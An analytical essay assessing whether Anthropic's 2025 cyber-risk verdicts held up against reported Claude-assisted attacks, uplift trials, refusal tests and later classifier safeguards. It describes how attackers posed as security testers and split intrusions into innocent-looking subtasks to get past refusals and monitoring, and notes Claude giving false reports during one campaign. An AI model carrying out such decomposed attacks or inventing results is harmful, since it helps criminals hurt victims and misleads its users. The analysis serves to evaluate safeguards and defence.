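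In May, Anthropic called ransomware a "sub-catastrophic" risk when explaining its tests, but in September it included ransomware among threats with very large and possibly catastrophic consequences. These descriptions can both be true if one attack is not a catastrophe but thousands of extra attacks are. In that case, a model's catastrophic risk would depend partly on how many criminals use it, which neither a CTF nor a report on a single campaign can measure.

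### Which descriptions the campaigns match

The table applies each description to the two main campaigns and to GTG-5004, the ransomware seller. The Sonnet 4.5 card came out after all three cases, so its rows show how the cases fit Anthropic's later thinking, not whether Anthropic broke an earlier promise.

| Description | GTG-2002 | GTG-1002 | GTG-5004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ASL-3": substantial uplift to unsophisticated attackers | Undecided, as the criminal's own skill is unknown | Not met; the group was skilled | Probably met |
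| "ASL-3": scaling out elite attackers | Not shown | Probably met | Not met |
| "ASL-4": substantial uplift to state attackers, or massive scaling | Not met | Too vague to decide | Not met |
| Sonnet 4.5 card: more high-consequence attacks by less sophisticated groups | Undecided | Not met | Not shown; no known attacks |
| Sonnet 4.5 card: dramatic rise in lower-consequence attacks | Met by one attacker at most; no total known | Not met | Unknown; depends on the buyers |
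| Sonnet 4.5 card: more, or worse, attacks of the most advanced kind | Not met | Doubtful; the techniques were familiar | Not met |
| RSP: sophisticated destructive attacks | Doubtful; no known destruction | Too vague to decide | Destructive product, but sophistication disputable |

GTG-2002 may not fit the "ASL-3" description, which concerns unsophisticated attackers. The criminal's instruction file covered relay attacks and the abuse of delegated permissions, which are advanced ways of taking over a Windows network. A novice could have copied the file or had Claude write it, but Anthropic hasn't said where it came from. The case still looks like a clear one of uplift, since Anthropic wrote that a single operator could now have the impact of "an entire cybercriminal team". Anthropic also wrote that such attacks would be "more difficult and time-consuming" by hand, which suggests that Claude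 saved the criminal a lot of work but doesn't show that the attacks would have been impossible without it.

The damage was far below the yearly totals in the card. If each of the 17 victims lost $10 million, the campaign cost $170 million, less than 0.2% of the lowest estimate of the yearly cost of attacks. The $170 million is probably too high, because the card's average is for large companies and some victims were religious institutions and local services.

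The sum looks different if many criminals work the same way. If N criminals each attack v victims a month, and each attack costs c, the yearly damage is:

D = 12 × N × v × c

With 17 victims a month at $10 million each, one criminal would cause about $2 billion of damage a year. Five such criminals could add 10% to the lowest estimate of total yearly damage, but adding 10% to the highest would take about 50. Some of their attacks would also replace ones that criminals would have carried out anyway. Anthropic described one such extortion campaign in August 2025. One campaign isn't a dramatic rise, but Anthropic doesn't say in its description of the threat how many attackers would make the rise dramatic.

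GTG-1002 fits part of the "ASL-3" description much better. In May, Anthropic had worried about elite groups using a purpose-built harness to run many operations at once, and four months later a state-sponsored group did so against about 30 organisations. Anthropic called the group "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated". The match is imperfect because the longer version of the scenario, unlike the short definition, is limited to attacks by non-state groups that could cause an economic catastrophe. GTG-1002 was state-sponsored and did not come close to causing one.

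It is harder to say whether the campaign also reached "ASL-4". Scaling out an elite group differs in degree from massively scaling up a state's operations, and Anthropic gave no figure for the difference. Anthropic's strongest evidence is Graham's preliminary estimate that one operator with Claude had done the work of ten people. A group with that advantage could run the same campaign with a tenth of the staff, or ten times as many campaigns with the same staff. Only the second would scale up its operations, and no public evidence shows which one GTG-1002 chose.

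Anthropic also wrote in November that the harness had given the attackers a scale "typically associated with nation-state campaigns". Claude reduced the number of people GTG-1002 needed for this, but the group already worked for a state and might have reached the same scale without Claude.

The ambiguity matters because Anthropic wrote in the September card that Sonnet 4.5 remained well below the ASL-4 thresholds in every area of concern, and it had reached a similar conclusion about Opus 4.1 in August. Those statements were wrong about hacking if a tenfold saving in labour counts as massive scaling. But if ASL-4 requires the expert discovery of new flaws, which Anthropic considered the most likely route to that level, nothing in the campaign contradicts them.

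GTG-5004 is the best match for uplift to an unsophisticated attacker. The seller's ransomware encrypted the first 256 kilobytes of each file, searched both the victim's machine and network drives, and deleted Windows' backup copies. Anthropic thought the seller could not have written the difficult parts alone. The first version of the ransomware predates Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so an older model may already have met the "ASL-3" description. The newer models were better at programming and would probably have met it too.

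That conclusion depends on Anthropic having judged the seller's skill correctly, and the company published little evidence of that skill. For GTG-5004, it published forum advertisements and an analysis of the product, but none of the seller's questions to Claude. It did give examples of questions in a separate case, in which North Korean workers used Claude to keep programming jobs abroad and asked such things as how to use Outlook. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who relied heavily on Claude to write code despite a strong knowledge of Windows. Heavy use of a model doesn't prove that someone needed it, because people delegate work they could do themselves.

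The RSP's definition covers destructive attacks, but neither main campaign is known to have destroyed anything. GTG-2002 stole data, and the simulated report on one victim lists destroying backups and encrypting the network only as possible next steps. GTG-1002 was a spying campaign. Only the ransomware seller had a product designed to make victims' files unusable, and that seller is not known to have broken into anything.

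GTG-1002 arguably still qualifies, because the RSP's own examples include extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. On a stricter reading, the examples must be destructive too. It is also unclear whether GTG-1002's intrusions were hard to detect. Anthropic detected the group within about two weeks, but by watching activity on its own service, which the victims could not see. Nobody has reported how many victims noticed the intruders unaided.

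No 2025 campaign is known to have matched the RSP's example of finding new zero-days, but a later one came close. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group, including at least two undergraduates, that had Claude search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The case is evidence that the danger in the RSP's example is realistic, but the attackers probably used newer models, so it is not evidence that the 2025 verdicts were wrong.

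### What an incident can't show about uplift

To apply the "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" descriptions, one has to estimate uplift. For a single attacker over a fixed period, it equals:

U = Y₁ − Y₀

Y₁ is the result with the model, such as the number of victims, and Y₀ is what the same attacker would have achieved without it. An investigator sees only Y₁, which was about 17 organisations for GTG-2002. Anthropic's account is compatible with the criminal being able to attack 15 of them by hand in the same month, or none. Claude would have added two victims and saved the criminal some time in the first case, and added all 17 victims in the second.

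It is also unclear what "without the model" should mean. An attacker who lost access to Claude in 2025 could have switched to another company's model, as the attacker in Mexico did when Claude got stuck. The uplift from Claude is therefore smaller than the uplift from AI in general whenever a rival model would have done nearly as well. Judging whether releasing Opus 4 made the world more dangerous requires a comparison with other available models, while judging whether AI makes attackers more dangerous requires a comparison with no AI.

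Published cases also tend to exaggerate the average effect. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had selected the most notable and novel operations, not typical misuse. That selection is unlikely to include criminals who tried Claude and gave up, or who saved a few hours on a break-in they would have managed anyway.

In that report, Anthropic tried to assess uplift by speed, scale and depth. In one case, attackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, a lone French-speaking activist tracked 42 targets and got into at least 14 of them. Depth is less clearly defined, but it seems to include how far an attacker can get in systems they don't understand. Anthropic observed that operators often set a general goal and left the model to work out how a victim's network was arranged.

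These figures are all values of Y₁. For Y₀, Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Its investigators are well placed to judge this, but they gave no matched cases or earlier rates to support it. A before-and-after comparison might have been possible for one attacker in the report, whom Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group that other companies also track. Anthropic wrote that automation had made this attacker faster, but did not say by how much.

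The newer approach corrects an assumption behind the Sonnet 4.5 verdict, that a lack of autonomy greatly reduces the risk. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that autonomy and harm are separate, and that people had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. It still thought that autonomy made attacks cheaper, which makes it worthwhile to attack targets that would once have yielded too little money. This could lead to a dramatic rise in small attacks.

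### Experiments with and without AI

A controlled experiment can estimate Y₀, the outcome without the model, by giving some people a model and withholding it from similar people. The Claude 4 card reports an uplift trial of this kind on acquiring biological weapons, but for hacking it reports only tests of the models themselves.

UK AISI commissioned such a trial for hacking from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three complete attacks involving networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. The models included Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet,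 either of which may have been used in the 2025 campaigns, along with two from OpenAI and one from Google.

The researchers found little clear benefit from access to AI. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. On the harder attacks, almost everyone failed with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant.

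A lack of statistical significance does not mean that the effect was zero. Suppose that half the participants were novices, with 39 in each group, and that 48% of those with AI finished the easiest attack compared with 30% of those without. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 39 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 39) ≈ 0.11

That gives a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +39 percentage points. The group sizes and completion rates are invented, apart from the 18-point gap, but they show why a trial of this size can miss a large effect. The results on the harder attacks are more informative, because far more of the participants with AI should have finished if the models could have guided ordinary people through those attacks.

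AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. The researchers interpreted this as help getting started, through basic skills or the motivation to carry on, rather than steady improvement at every stage. This is milder uplift than the "ASL-3" description suggests, though it could still turn some curious people into attackers.

The trial supports Anthropic's verdict on unsophisticated attackers better than anything in the system cards, because it measured people working with models. But the participants used the models as chatbots, while both main campaigns used Claude Code, which runs commands itself. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. An attacker with a prepared cover story may lose less time to refusals.

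RAND's next experiment suggests how much the chatbot setup could matter. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and people intervened only when programs stopped responding.

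In this comparison, Claude Code replaced the chatbots and newer models replaced those of 2025, so it can't show whether a novice with Claude Code and Opus 4.1 would have succeeded in September 2025. The result also slightly overstates the models' ability, because the researchers saw one model build on progress that another had left on the target. To separate the effects of the two changes, someone would have to run the same challenges with Claude Code and Opus 4.1.

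Evidence on skilled attackers comes mostly from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges that the training company Hack The Box held in November 2025. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes an analysis of 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents, which connected to the contest through MCP under human supervision. The teams with AI completed significantly more of the challenges. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams but weaker outcomes for less skilled ones.

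The setup resembles GTG-1002's, with people supervising agents that use tools through MCP, and the gains for experienced teams fit the ASL-3 worry about elite groups. But the teams entered as one type or the other instead of being assigned at random, so those able to build a working agent may already have been better hackers. Hack The Box also sells training, and its chief executive used the results to recommend investing in "AI-fluent teams".

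The results of the NeuroGrid competition and the RAND trial seem to conflict on who benefits from AI. In the RAND trial, novices gained more than technical participants, though the difference was uncertain, while in NeuroGrid the less skilled teams did worse with AI. The tasks may explain this, since a chatbot can explain an unfamiliar term to a beginner, but someone directing an agent has to notice when it goes wrong. If so, the same model could help novices a little through a chat window and professionals a great deal through a harness.

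Two smaller studies examined different questions. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 people who used an AI assistant during a live 24-hour contest, and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. This comparison can show what people add to AI, but the study had no comparable group working without AI. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one beginner and compared the results with those of people who had attempted a national competition, but one person is too few to estimate an average effect.

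None of these studies measured the kind of scale that made the campaigns stand out. The RAND participants worked through prepared challenges, so a technical participant who finished 1.4 times as fast could at best have attacked 1.4 times as many targets in the same time. GTG-1002's operators could leave Claude working on several organisations while they did something else. To measure that advantage, researchers would have to give skilled people a long list of targets and a fixed number of hours, and count how many they broke into with and without an agent.

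### Does the absence of a catastrophe vindicate the verdict?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the catastrophe the company ruled out did not happen. Neither main campaign caused losses anywhere near the scale Anthropic had in mind, and the RAND trial gives independent reason to doubt that models of that period could turn ordinary people into dangerous hackers.

The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence than it sounds, because catastrophes are rare even when the danger is real. Suppose that releasing a model created a 10% chance of a catastrophe per year, which most people would consider unacceptable. The chance of getting through the first four months without one would still be:

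0.9^(4/12) ≈ 97%

Four months without a much worse attack after the release of Opus 4 are therefore almost as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one. Anthropic also banned both attackers' accounts. Its verdict was about what the models could do, so any harm the bans prevented doesn't support the verdict. The kind of harm that did occur is better evidence for it. Both campaigns relied on familiar methods, and Claude's false reports slowed GTG-1002 down, which suggests that the models lacked some of the abilities a much worse attack would have needed.

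A critic can still object that the verdict was too narrow. In May, Anthropic defined an informal "ASL-3" level for hacking and described how attackers might use a model that reached it. It then concluded that the models were not catastrophically risky, without saying whether they had reached that level. The definition mentions unsophisticated and elite attackers, but not catastrophe. GTG-1002 probably met the part about elite attackers, and GTG-5004 the part about unsophisticated ones.

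The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the verdict false. Anthropic could reply that the definition was shorthand for the scenarios that follow it in the card, which involve catastrophic attacks or a substantial rise in small ones. On that reading, one spy group and one ransomware seller are not enough. But that reply depends on words such as "substantial", to which Anthropic had attached no number. A hospital or company reading the card before the campaigns could have learned that Anthropic did not expect a catastrophe, but not whether it expected Claude to help a criminal extort 17 organisations in a month.

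## Checking what the verdicts decided about safeguards

Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking in 2025, so a more alarming test verdict would not have required any particular safeguard. The models' safety levels depended on other dangers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 were released under ASL-2, the baseline, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 under the stricter ASL-3. The attackers may have used models from either level.

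### Why Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had different levels

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. Opus 4 had done much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks such as acquiring a virus, and some outside testers found it unlike any model they had tested before. Sonnet 4 had improved less and stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic kept Opus 4.1 at ASL-3 for the same reasons as Opus 4.

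For weapons, Anthropic brought in stricter safeguards simply because it could not rule out the danger, but uncertainty about hacking had the opposite effect. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic said it was "too uncertain to make commitments" about hacking. It did not know whether a single cyberattack was likely to cause a catastrophe, which it defined as hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths.

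Hacking skill also helps defenders, whereas Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences against such weapons to improve as models did. That is a fair argument for lighter safeguards on hacking, but it meant that no rule required stronger safeguards after a bad cyber verdict.

### What ASL-3 covered

Even if an alarming verdict had led Anthropic to move Sonnet 4 up to ASL-3, little would have changed for a hacker. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) divides the ASL-3 measures into security and deployment. The security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They include limits on outgoing network traffic and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions. Neither attacker needed to steal the weights, because both used Claude through accounts.

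The main deployment measure was a set of classifiers, separate models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and can block an answer as Claude writes it. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and acceptable conversations. At first they "focused exclusively on biological weapons", and the company was considering extending them only to some related weapons. It also paid outside researchers to report jailbreaks and monitored public forums for them, again focusing mainly on weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the purpose of the deployment measures in the same way.

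With the ASL-3 safeguards on, Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of openly harmful requests, up from 98.43% without them. Anthropic reported that the safeguards had blocked all the harmful answers to biology prompts, but it reported no such effect for cyberattacks, which the test also covered.

A more alarming verdict could still have mattered if it had led Anthropic to train a similar classifier for hacking. The company already had the technique in May 2025. Such a classifier would have hindered professional security testers, who ask for much the same help as criminals.

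### Testing whether Claude would refuse

Anthropic tested willingness separately from ability. For the Claude 4 card, it gave the models coding tools and 150 requests that clearly broke its rules. It also gave them two sets of 50 requests, covering borderline and harmless ones, to check that they did not refuse too much. Averaged over the three sets, Opus 4 scored 88%, Sonnet 4 scored 90% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 85%. These scores also reward helping with harmless requests, so they are not refusal rates for malicious ones. Anthropic wrote that its other safeguards, including monitoring, raised both new models to nearly 100%.

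For Opus 4.1, Anthropic repeated the three tests and reported "similar levels of compliance" to Opus 4, without scores.

The September card for Sonnet 4.5 has a more relevant test, set in Claude Code. Anthropic used three kinds of request:

- Overt requests had an obvious criminal purpose, such as writing a program that encrypts files and demands payment.
- Covert requests sounded routine but involved a file containing malicious code.
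- Dual-use requests involved similar files but had a defensive purpose, such as a report on how the malware behaves. Here the model was supposed to help.

Anthropic ran the test with and without two additions already used in Claude Code: extra instructions on telling defensive work from malicious work, and a reminder to check whether each file the model reads is malicious. In November, Anthropic published results from a revised set of 49 malicious prompts, each run ten times. The table shows how often each model refused. Where it gives two figures, the second is the refusal rate with the additions.

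| Test | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 prohibited coding requests | 89.3% | 96.0% | 98.7% |
| Claude Code, overt (September) | 80.0%; 98.9% | Not given | 95.6%; 100% |
| Claude Code, covert (September) | 77.0%; 95.3% | Not given | 52.4%; 96.3% |
| Claude Code, 49 malicious prompts (November) | Not given | 48.2%; 84.3% | 63.1%; 95.1% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Opus 4.1 refused 96% of the older requests but fewer than half of the November ones. Even with the additions, it complied with about one in six. That is the most informative refusal score for GTG-1002's campaign, since Opus 4.1 is one of the models most likely to have been used and the attackers used Claude Code. Anthropic published the score about two months after the attacks.

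### How a long operation could pass both kinds of test

The attackers mostly avoided requests that resembled these malicious prompts. Both groups posed as legitimate security testers. Anthropic also found that each small task GTG-1002's harness assigned looked legitimate in isolation, so the larger purpose was not visible to the Claude instances doing the work.

In a refusal test, help with such tasks can count as a success. The November set also had 61 dual-use and harmless prompts, on tasks such as scanning networks, testing websites for flaws and analysing data from a security test. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 helped with 94% of them, and with 99% once the additions were in place. Those are good scores for a product that security professionals use every day, but they also mean that someone who passes for a professional will usually get help.

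Refusals had not noticeably lowered the scores on the capability tests, so those scores show what a model can do when it complies. The refusal tests show whether it refuses when a single request, or a file that comes with it, reveals the harm. Neither kind of test shows whether a model will carry out an attack when the harm is visible only from all the requests together. A model could therefore refuse nearly every malicious request in the test, get an accurate capability score, and still do most of the work of an intrusion.

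A simplified calculation shows how much depends on seeing the whole. Suppose that one in 1,000 users who ask for security work is an attacker, and that each task is 1.2 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest tester. If the tasks are independent pieces of evidence, the odds that the user is an attacker after n tasks are:

odds = (1 / 999) × 1.2ⁿ

After one task, the probability is still only about 0.1%, so an instance of Claude that sees only that task has almost no grounds for suspicion, and refusing would be unreasonable. After 50 tasks it is about 90%, which gives a system that sees all of them strong grounds. The numbers are invented, and the real ratio may be closer to 1 because an authorised test involves many of the same steps. But a monitor that follows whole accounts can also detect patterns that no single task reveals, such as one customer "testing" 30 unrelated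 organisations at once.

Anthropic had some evidence that long conversations were a weak point. In May, it wrote that lengthy conversations, or ones presented as research or education, sometimes led to answers that were not clearly harmless. By September, it had built automated tests with conversations of up to 15 turns. Sonnet 4 failed 20 to 40% of these tests in several risk areas, and Sonnet 4.5 did much better. The tests covered eight areas, including romance scams and biological weapons, but not hacking. Even a 15-turn hacking test would have been short compared with GTG-1002's operations, some of which lasted several days.

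### How Anthropic found the campaigns

After its ad hoc threat hunting found GTG-2002, Anthropic shared technical indicators with partners and began developing a classifier for this type of activity and a second detection method meant to bring similar behaviour into its routine enforcement. The routine system worked in at least one other case, as the same report lists the "auto-disruption" of a North Korean campaign to distribute malware.

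GTG-1002's cover story worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but Anthropic wrote that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. The calculation above would predict this, since evidence builds up over time. Anthropic did not say which system detected the attack. The classifier it had started building after GTG-2002 may have helped, but we can't tell from the dates alone.

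Detection came too late to prevent several break-ins. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for detecting hacking. It also started work on prototypes for detecting autonomous attacks early and on ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts. These changes did not stop the attacker in Mexico, who used a similar cover story soon afterwards.

### Safeguards on later models

The Opus 4.5 card, published less than two weeks after the report on GTG-1002, comes closest to tying a model's safeguards to the campaigns. After describing the campaigns, Anthropic wrote that it might have to reconsider its safeguards as well as its tests. It promised more effort against cyber threats but still set no threshold, and it dropped the informal use of "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" for hacking. Anthropic did not attribute any specific new restriction on Opus 4.5 to the campaigns.

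By mid-2026 Anthropic was matching safeguards to hacking ability explicitly. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June 2026, Anthropic described classifiers that check all traffic and sort hacking-related exchanges into three groups:

| Group | Example in the card | Blocked by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | None given | Yes |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Yes |
| Dual use | Detecting vulnerabilities | No |

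Professionals who need the blocked help can apply for an exemption, so a user's claim to be a security tester should no longer be enough to get help with an exploit. This addresses the weakness that both 2025 attackers used.

With its safeguards off, Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of the real software flaws in CyberGym, which Anthropic had earlier used to retest Sonnet 4. With the default safeguards on, it scored zero on CyberGym and on two other tests of finding or exploiting flaws. The tasks in these tests are undisguised, so the results don't show how well the classifiers would detect a disguised attack. Much of GTG-1002's campaign also consisted of work such as scanning, trying stolen passwords and sorting stolen files, which the card doesn't place in any of the three groups.

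Anthropic justified these safeguards by capability, scaling them to what a model can do and how much it adds to other widely available tools. Sonnet 5's protections are therefore similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which are better at hacking than Sonnet 5 but far behind Mythos 5. Given known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a complete exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, while Sonnet 5 never did. Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 on its public chat service. The card's section on hacking does not mention the 2025 campaigns. The clearest public link between the campaigns and the classifiers is in the incident reports, where Anthropic described what it built in response.

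In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, and pointed to safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may explain this, but attackers also had less access to Mythos, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it finds. In one case from the same report, involving older or smaller models, an attacker stole a company's AI access keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key lets an attacker work under a real customer's identity, so checking who holds the account is less likely to expose the attacker.
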